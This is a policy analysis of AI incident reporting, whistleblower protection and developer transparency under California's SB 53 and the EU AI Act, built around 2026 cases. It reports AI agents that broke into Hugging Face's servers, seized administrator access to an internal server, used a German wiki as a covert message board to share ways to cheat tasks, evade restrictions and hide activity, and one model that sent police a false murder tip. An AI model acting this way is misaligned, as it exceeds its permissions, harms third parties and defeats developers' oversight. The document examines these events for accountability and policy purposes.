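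The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, gives a clearer basis for a report because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so it would have had until 25 July to report.

Some lawyers think the Act did not apply at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's legal analysis concludes that developers could therefore avoid the reporting duty for a model they are still testing, however dangerous it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* makes a similar point about Hugging Face, since OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible.

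This objection is weaker for the Hugging Face attack, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. One agent running on it executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied private data into a public dataset. OpenAI had switched off the model's hacking filters, but it was still a model on sale. The Commission would not say which versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Act's duty to notify the Commission of a large model can also apply before training ends, so it would be odd to require that notice and then ignore an attack by the same model a month later.

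Still, only about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had tested only the internal model, the attack could have been nearly as damaging and the lawyers' objection would have been much stronger. Developers often test their most capable models before release, so the laws have a serious gap if the objection is right.

OpenAI's later reporting to the EU has been inconsistent. It reported the German website case, where nobody had shown any measurable harm. It did not report a separate security incident known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about RubyGems anyway and was in contact with OpenAI. But a developer can defend almost any decision about whether to report when neither the Act nor past practice shows how serious an incident must be.

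The Commission may soon have to take a position. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

### How governments found out

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion, stopped it and gave the first public warning by publishing an account five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI's announcement identified the attacker, which Hugging Face's account had not.

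| Who | How they learned of the attack |
|---|---|
| The public | From Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |
| Law enforcement | From Hugging Face by 16 July, before anyone knew the attacker, and later from OpenAI |
| The EU AI Office | From OpenAI |
| California | Without an incident report under SB 53 |

So the public got most of its information because two companies chose to share it. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish this much detail. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies generally decide how, when and what to report after such break-ins.

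Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well here, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI would have taken a large risk by staying silent. A developer whose agents enter a company that never notices has much less reason to disclose it.

The EU AI Office also found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient, and then sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

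### Would broader rules have given an earlier warning?

Arnold and Llerena propose that theft of a model and loss of control should be reportable even when nobody gets hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that expose a safety or security failure. A developer would not have to establish that its model had "deceived" anyone, which it may not be able to do before investigating. Regulators could adjust the list as they learn which events are informative.

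OpenAI's own account makes it possible to test these proposals. The company had several signs of trouble before it connected its agents to Hugging Face. For each sign, the table shows when a report would have been due if the deadline had run from that sign, under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will use and under California's 15-day limit.

| What OpenAI's staff saw | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
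|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents scanning the internal network and using a server as a message board | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| An administrator-level takeover of that server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

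The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Under a rule that covered only escapes into other organisations' computers, the reporting period would probably have begun on 20 July, so even with the shorter deadline the government would have received a report two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. With that deadline, a rule that covered security failures inside the company could have produced a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in. With California's 15-day deadline, the same rule would have produced it on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face went public. California would have needed both a broader definition and a shorter deadline to get an earlier warning.

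Even then, someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the event was worth reporting. On 27 June the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, so they might not have thought of telling the government. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaw it had found and restarted hacking tests two days later. The managers in charge of the response did not understand what the message board meant, although another team had noticed similar activity in May.

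A specific rule would help with this, such as requiring a report whenever a model gains administrator access that nobody gave it, including on its developer's own systems. The staff on duty could apply that rule without judging whether the event was "unexpected" or increased catastrophic risk. On 5 July they had evidence that a model had gained such access. Writing the report might also have led someone to ask other teams what they had seen.

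It is much less certain that a report on 8 July would have protected Hugging Face. Officials would have read about an internal server and a flaw that OpenAI said it had fixed. The agents did not find the Hugging Face credentials they used in the attack until 10 July, so the report could not have named the victim. At best, a knowledgeable official might have asked OpenAI why it had restarted the tests so soon.

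OpenAI supplied all of these dates, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine how it handled the warning signs. A regulator with the investigative powers that Arnold and Llerena recommend could check the dates.

Speed matters less for governments preparing for open models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If an open model does so six months after the attack, a first report on 8 July instead of 21 July would have added 13 days, or about 7%, to the time available. The content of the report could matter more. The announcement on 21 July left out the message board and the agents' division of labour, which a company would want to know about before criminals use a downloaded model to attack it in a similar way. OpenAI published its full account of both 36 days later. Arnold and Llerena also favour a short early notice followed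 by a thorough report. That would suit both purposes if the second report had a deadline too.

They also want regular reports on unreleased models. An internal-use summary sent to California for April to June could have mentioned the agents' behaviour in May. But SB 53 requires developers to summarise only the assessments they make. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty rewards a company for assessing less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments.

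The same problem could arise with broader incident reporting. OpenAI discovered how far its agents would go because it ran demanding tests with the filters off. A developer that ran easier tests or kept fewer logs would have less to report. Arnold and Llerena would let companies submit some reports in anonymous or combined form, so that a careful developer is not penalized for finding more problems than a careless one. That seems sensible for minor events, but when a model has broken into another company's systems, officials need to know whose model it was.

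## What do whistleblower channels add?

A developer can report an incident only after someone in charge has recognised it as one. If someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May 2026 had told a regulator, the government could have heard about the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Employees can also describe things that leave no document for an inspector to request, such as a safety test that a manager cancelled to save time. They know whether a company follows the policies it has published. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the law for the first time lets employees correct a company's claims about its safety framework, though only by telling the authorities.

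Whistleblowers can't report what nobody at the company knows. OpenAI's staff, for example, learned of their agents' part in the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced it.

### Who SB 53 protects

California's older whistleblower statute forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but only for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI says it is unclear who that includes. Depending on how broadly the definition is read, it could cover everyone who works on information security or just a few members of the safety team.

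A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, according to the text on FindLaw. The belief can turn out to be wrong, as long as it was reasonable. The report can go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

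Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the employee who filed a report monthly updates on the investigation, and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from anyone accused in it.

LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their job once the company identified them, and have no claim under this part of the law. The law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person, which may be easy if only a few people could have known about the problem.

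An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps employees a good deal, since the employer holds most of the evidence about a dismissal. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53, so the employee's lawsuit is the greater risk for a large developer.

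### Would it have covered a warning in July?

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the Attorney General on 5 July that a model had taken over an internal server. The engineer could have argued that OpenAI was failing to report an incident, but OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it. There could have been no violation until after 20 July, nine days after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

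The engineer could instead have reported a danger, but only if the job counted as "covered" and the engineer reasonably believed that the danger reached the law's threshold for a catastrophe. An employee would have needed courage to rely on this because of one compromised server.

The best ground for a report would probably have been that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. Any employee can report such a breach immediately, even if nobody has been hurt. Whether this ground applied would have depended on what the framework promised about monitoring tests, so a company that makes vague promises leaves its staff with less they can safely report.

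The danger provision could work better for capabilities. If a covered employee learned that an unreleased model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and that the company was handling the model carelessly, the employee could tell the Attorney General weeks or months before the company had to publish a model report. The government would have more time before an open-weight model could give the same help.

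### Gaps in the California law

SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that this was a mistake. Meta and Anthropic both blamed some of the break-ins involving their models on Irregular, a testing company that had wrongly left the models online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Irregular says it has fixed the problem. Its staff were probably better placed than anyone at Meta or Anthropic to notice that the models were online.

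San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* quotes a critic who says the law's final text covers "only certain people that work in certain parts of an AI company". Other groups, some funded by AI companies, told the newspaper that too much mandatory transparency could hold back the leading developers. That is a reason to be careful about what companies must publish, but it applies much less to confidential reports to the Attorney General, which competitors don't see.

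The law also leaves out many dangers. LawAI notes that the law might not protect an employee who foresaw criminals directing a model in a huge cyberattack, because the model would be acting under human oversight. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, covering contractors and reports of a serious danger to even one person.

According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she denies. Concerns like hers fall far outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

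Confidentiality agreements used to obstruct whistleblowers more than they do now. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks that were not yet illegal. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements broke federal law. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, knows of no public outcome from that complaint. It also records that Anthropic dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements.

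SB 53 now forbids contracts that block the reports it protects. It does not explicitly protect someone who speaks to the public, even about an imminent danger. LawAI also doubts that the term "federal authority" includes members of Congress. An employee who wanted to warn hospitals would still need to consult a lawyer first.

California's employment law also covers only people whose contracts are under California law. An engineer at Moonshot in Beijing is presumably not covered, so governments will learn little through this channel about the foreign developers that release many of the best open-weight models.

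### The European tool and the federal bill

The EU's AI Office accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which seems to include the contractors whom California left out. People can write anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, and a secure inbox lets officials ask them questions without learning who they are. California does not require such anonymity for reports to the Attorney General. It would benefit from copying the inbox, because a first report often omits something officials need.

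The Commission launched its AI Act whistleblower tool before the EU's general protection against retaliation covered reports about the Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission said this protection would apply from 2 August 2026. Until then, whistleblowers mostly had to rely on confidentiality, although existing law already protected some reports about matters such as product safety and privacy. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the AI Office should tell a whistleblower what it has done.

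Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has the expertise to deal with them. They would get anonymity there, but an engineer in San Francisco probably could not use European law to win back a job.

People outside the industry can submit complaints through a separate tool, and the AI Office has another channel for companies that build products on someone else's model (CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*).

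The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities" as well as violations, so an employee could presumably report poor protection of a model's weights before anyone stole them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups have written in support of the bill, and Grassley argues that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from coming forward.

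The bill has been with the Senate's health and labour committee since the day Grassley introduced it. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later action and only one cosponsor among the committee's 23 members. In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues still described federal protection as a proposal. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

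### The warnings inside OpenAI

No official count of whistleblower reports about frontier developers is public in California or the EU. Public information about insiders' warnings comes from journalists and the insiders themselves.

In the most important case, two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the report's opening. The newspaper saw emails in which the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

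An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), a long summary of the newspaper's article by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网. The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker, because it is the employees' word, and they may not have known about everything the company did.

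The warning came early enough to be useful. OpenAI itself concluded in August that earlier signals could have prevented the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). But the employees wrote to their own executives, and there is no sign that a government heard from them. The public learned of the emails 80 days after the break-in.

Another insider had said anonymously in July that related incidents had been going on for a while and that agents had left notes for later versions of themselves. OpenAI confirmed the notes in August, so the insider had given the public an accurate outline about a month before the company did.

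Internal objections sometimes stop a release. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns, 凤凰网 reports. The company was already under intense public scrutiny, which probably made the researchers harder to ignore.

### Dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, who had also been the technical contact for METR, says OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal. The third, Jasmine Wang, says the company accused her of reading an executive's email after giving her access to it for recruiting (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

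OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The company has not linked the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Without the details, outsiders can't tell who is right.

If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 would probably not help, because it does not protect disclosures to METR. This is a serious weakness, since outside investigators depend on a developer's staff to answer their questions. The three wrote in a joint letter that colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI may use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

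Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much larger public effect. In a post, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the post got more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed the warning. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling systems smarter than people.

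Members of Congress called for new rules that week, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). The New York City Council invited Coxon and representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on 5 October. Three of the companies agreed to come after the council threatened to subpoena them (The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026)).

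Coxon's warning was mainly a judgement about where AI is heading, so it gave governments little they could check. Hubinger's remark that there was no plan was more informative, since Hubinger's job is to know whether there is one. But neither statement described a particular hazard that hospitals or software companies could prepare for.

One of the council's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. Under a law with the same maximum fine as SB 53, a 30% share would be at most $300,000 for one violation, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked.

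### Can officials use what they hear?

Even an accurate report may cover only a small part of the problem. The two OpenAI employees knew that monitoring was poor, but they could not have known that agents would attack Hugging Face. An official who received their emails would have had to know what good monitoring looks like and then get records from other teams.

California is beginning to acquire that expertise. The Attorney General's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer. One person would struggle to test a claim that a model can help make a biological weapon, so the office would probably need help from CAISI or an outside evaluator. It also has to work with Cal OES. Companies send their incident reports to Cal OES, but employees who want to report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law have to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If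 the two state offices don't compare reports, neither may notice that an employee and a company have described the same event differently.

The first official figures are due under SB 53, which ETO AGORA reproduces in full. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report on covered employees' disclosures, with the information anonymised and combined. This protects the people who come forward but will make the figures hard to interpret. A total of zero could mean that staff had nothing to report or that they were afraid to report. The figures would be more useful if the Attorney General also included how many reports led to an inquiry and how many of those inquiries found a problem. These additions would identify nobody if the numbers were large enough.

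## How much do developers leave out, delay or soften?

Most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the developers, and few officials can check it. Mission Local reported that at the state hearing on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs California's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times this year.

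### Missing assessments

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated "High" for hacking. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to catch such a model deceiving people, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. That would breach the company's own framework and therefore violate SB 53.

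OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not have it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model report. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

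OpenAI also admitted that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Even by its own interpretation, then, the safeguards depend on a measurement it can't yet make properly. Fortune (2026) reported that after the attack on Hugging Face in July, experts again asked whether OpenAI had the misalignment safeguards in place, this time for models it used internally.

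The second complaint looks stronger. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law and the EU Code. The company promised to assign each new model to one of three risk tiers for each of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

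OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework and rated Astra "Critical" for hacking. But the framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the summer's break-ins had made most urgent. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the model report.

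Earlier disputes were about whether developers had published a report at all, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 in 2025. That September, Hersey (2025) reported that civil society groups were worried Google DeepMind was avoiding its voluntary commitments through a new way of releasing models. Covered developers in California must now publish a report, so disputes are now about what it contains.

### What outside reviews found

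The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about a flagship model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave IBM 95, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The 13 companies averaged 40, well below the year before (Stanford University, *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, 2025). Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers prepared the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

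The index also covers training data and environmental impact, so an average of 40 doesn't mean that companies hide 60% of the dangers. IBM, which scored highest, does not build the most capable models. The result for xAI matters more for early warning, because Stanford HAI found that the company shared nothing about its model's risks or what it did to reduce them.

Yet xAI did well in another review published the same month. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used AI models to score the public documentation of 50 models, with 45% of the weight on safety tests and critical risks. It gave xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic about 80%, and most other developers less than 60%. The two reviews used different criteria, and the Atlas scored xAI's Grok 4.1 while the index scored the older Grok 3, so a government shouldn't rely on either score alone.

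The Atlas found the largest gap in what developers wrote about deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 points in total, or about three each. If a report doesn't describe how often a model normally deceives people, officials will struggle to judge whether a later case shows the increased risk that makes deception reportable in California.

A document can cover every topic and still commit the company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These low scores matter because California now enforces the frameworks, even though a young industry was bound to do badly by the standards of much older ones.

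### Changes that companies don't announce

Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' frameworks that could still be found and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

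Suppose a company used to test its models every three months and now does so every six. The change is announced if the company writes that it will test less often, partially announced if it writes that it has revised its testing schedule, and silent if it mentions nothing about testing. If *S* is the number of silent changes, *P* the number of partially announced ones and *M* the number of all material changes, then:

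strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M* = 64%

lenient rate = *S* / *M* = 30%

The companies' accounts clearly described 36% of the changes, mentioned 34% vaguely and left out 30%. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

The figures have some limitations. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also made the commitment stronger in another way, which raises the share of weakenings. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Repeated runs of the model mostly agreed, but they could share the same mistakes.

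Companies differ considerably in how easy they make it to follow revisions. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for its voluntary policy, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. But Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework it wrote to comply with the law, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old texts.

### The German wiki

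In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began to use DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were apparently working on a test of web research and had permission to use the web (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). Over about two months they made 15,000 to 18,000 posts, depending on the count. They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

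Four outside researchers found the activity in late August while searching the web for traces of AI agents. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings on 4 September. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and the site's logs showed repeated visits from OpenAI employees after the episode. Also on 4 September, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, cited two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people also said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation of such activity.

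OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in its August report on that attack. This is a weak excuse, because the same report has a section on agents that used an internal file server to exchange messages in May. A sentence about agents doing much the same on an outside website would have fitted there.

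After the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026).

Volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the report (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026), and Fortune (2026) soon counted 12. Outsiders could find these sites only because the agents had written on public pages rather than on a private server.

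The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether the report was late. If OpenAI learned of the episode on 10 August and the Code's 15-day deadline applied, a report on 25 August would have been on time, and one filed on 5 September, after the press coverage, would have been 11 days late. The Commission could publish the dates when OpenAI learned of the episode and reported it without revealing any trade secrets.

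It is also unclear whether any fixed deadline applied. In *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Constantin (2026) points out that the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that agents filling up a disused wiki fit neither category well.

### The false murder tip

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have misled nobody, but a more plausible one could have led police to an innocent person. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October, along with others in which Claude had acted on real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported that month.

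OpenAI's critics accuse it of staying silent about something it knew. Anthropic took two months to report, at least partly because it hadn't noticed, and it isn't clear how much of that time passed before it did. A shorter reporting deadline would have helped in OpenAI's case, but Anthropic mainly needed to search its records sooner. SB 53 probably didn't require a report in either case.

### Finding or incident?

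OpenAI called the wiki episode a case of "misalignment", meaning its agents had not done what people intended, and compared it to cases the company had already disclosed. The label matters because the EU Code sets no deadline for reporting an unexpected research finding. OpenAI said the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

OpenAI's position has some merit, because anyone may edit a wiki and the agents stole nothing. But they filled a stranger's website with thousands of messages to evade their developer's rules. A better test than the label would be whether a model did something on other people's computers that its developer had not authorised. Both the wiki and the Philadelphia tip would count as incidents under that test.

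Anthropic's wording also varies. It called Claude's four break-ins "cybersecurity incidents" and the later cases, including the false tip, "unintended model actions". Governments have no common vocabulary to hold companies to. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response.

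Companies can also influence the tone of outside reports. According to Redwood Research, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack changed the "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" of their report after feedback from OpenAI, which had restricted the scope of their investigation. To their credit, the investigators disclosed this, and some of the changes were corrections, but readers still can't tell whether any of them made OpenAI look better.

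### Are alarming disclosures just marketing?

Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products, rather than soften it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that OpenAI's apology for the attack on Hugging Face "doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI described models so capable that they broke out of a test, when it could have described a company that turned off its own safeguards and built a poor container. It also made the victim a customer by bringing Hugging Face into its access programme for security work. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes an industry's grandest claims at face value.

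Klonick doesn't think OpenAI staged the attack. Bruce Schneier takes a similar view in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security). He calls the attack a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but says its implications are real.

The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that alarming disclosures are mainly marketing. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki, although publicizing it would have advertised the agents' ingenuity nearly as well. AISI's tests supported much of what Anthropic had written about Mythos Preview. Warnings can also reduce sales. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it withheld the access that customers need to automate their use of the model at scale. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and the company's safety claims.

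Companies are likely to be more forthcoming about a model's dangerous capabilities than about losing control of it, because only the capabilities make them look good. Weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that the model might reach a "Critical" rating for hacking, but it published no loss-of-control tier. It did publish one unflattering result, that Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

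People with opposite aims use the same events in their lobbying, so lobbying doesn't show that a disclosure is false. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI executives arriving in Washington after the summer's disclosures with rival plans, some for spreading powerful AI and others for containing it. Hugging Face's frustration with the safeguards on American closed models led to an industry alliance, which Platformer regards mostly as an effort to present open models as safety tools.

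Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, finds that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This distrust may lead officials to ignore an accurate warning because of who gave it.

### Why candour is expensive

The Midas Project based its first complaint on OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had rated the model lower, nobody could have accused it of omitting the safeguards for the "High" level. A developer that is unsure how to rate a model now has a legal reason to choose the lower rating.

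Admissions can also appear in court filings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A company can admit to such a number only if it has counted its incidents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet tested any of its claims.

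Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and then lists four other incidents, including the Philadelphia tip. All four involve OpenAI or Anthropic, which have published accounts of many such events. The suits may be justified, and fear of more may make companies test more carefully, but it may also make them put less in writing.

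Duties that depend on an assessment create a similar problem, as Arnold and Llerena warned about California's internal-use summaries. Under OpenAI's reading of its own framework, better tests of autonomy could add to its obligations but not reduce them. A company that delays developing those tests avoids paying for them, and perhaps for the safeguards too.

### Making the reports more reliable

SB 53 already has the most obvious remedy, penalties for false statements, but a company whose framework is vague can nearly always claim the law's good-faith exception by arguing that it read the framework differently. The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small. A product that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $19 million a week, so a developer that skipped an assessment to avoid a week's delay would gain far more than it paid in fines, even if the state caught it every time. The EU's much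 larger fines also cover incomplete information, as The Next Web notes.

Someone still has to find what a developer leaves out, and SB 53 dropped the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the talks.

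The companies fear that evaluators who work on their premises will take secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company staff watch the evaluators, and another would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, but the second proposal would make it harder to compare companies, which is much of what a government needs. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for on-site evaluations (The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026)). It would help if auditors could send their full findings to a regulator, which would settle disputes over what the public may read. Otherwise the company under review can remove unfavorable evidence by calling it a trade secret.

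Setting minimum contents for reports would take fewer resources. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers to disclose whether they ran tests they did not report, and whether they tested a different version from the one they released. Zhu proposes that companies list every commitment they change, since the justification that California requires explains why a framework changed but may not show what changed. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers could treat such a standard as the most they need to disclose. Readers would then lose substantial information from a company that now publishes hundreds of pages, but less from one that publishes almost nothing.

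The most useful minimum disclosure would be a line for each major risk, giving either the assessment result or the words "not assessed". Developers would then gain much less from skipping an assessment, because the gap would be visible on the day of release. Readers would have seen for themselves that Astra had no published tier for loss of control, which it took a watchdog to discover.

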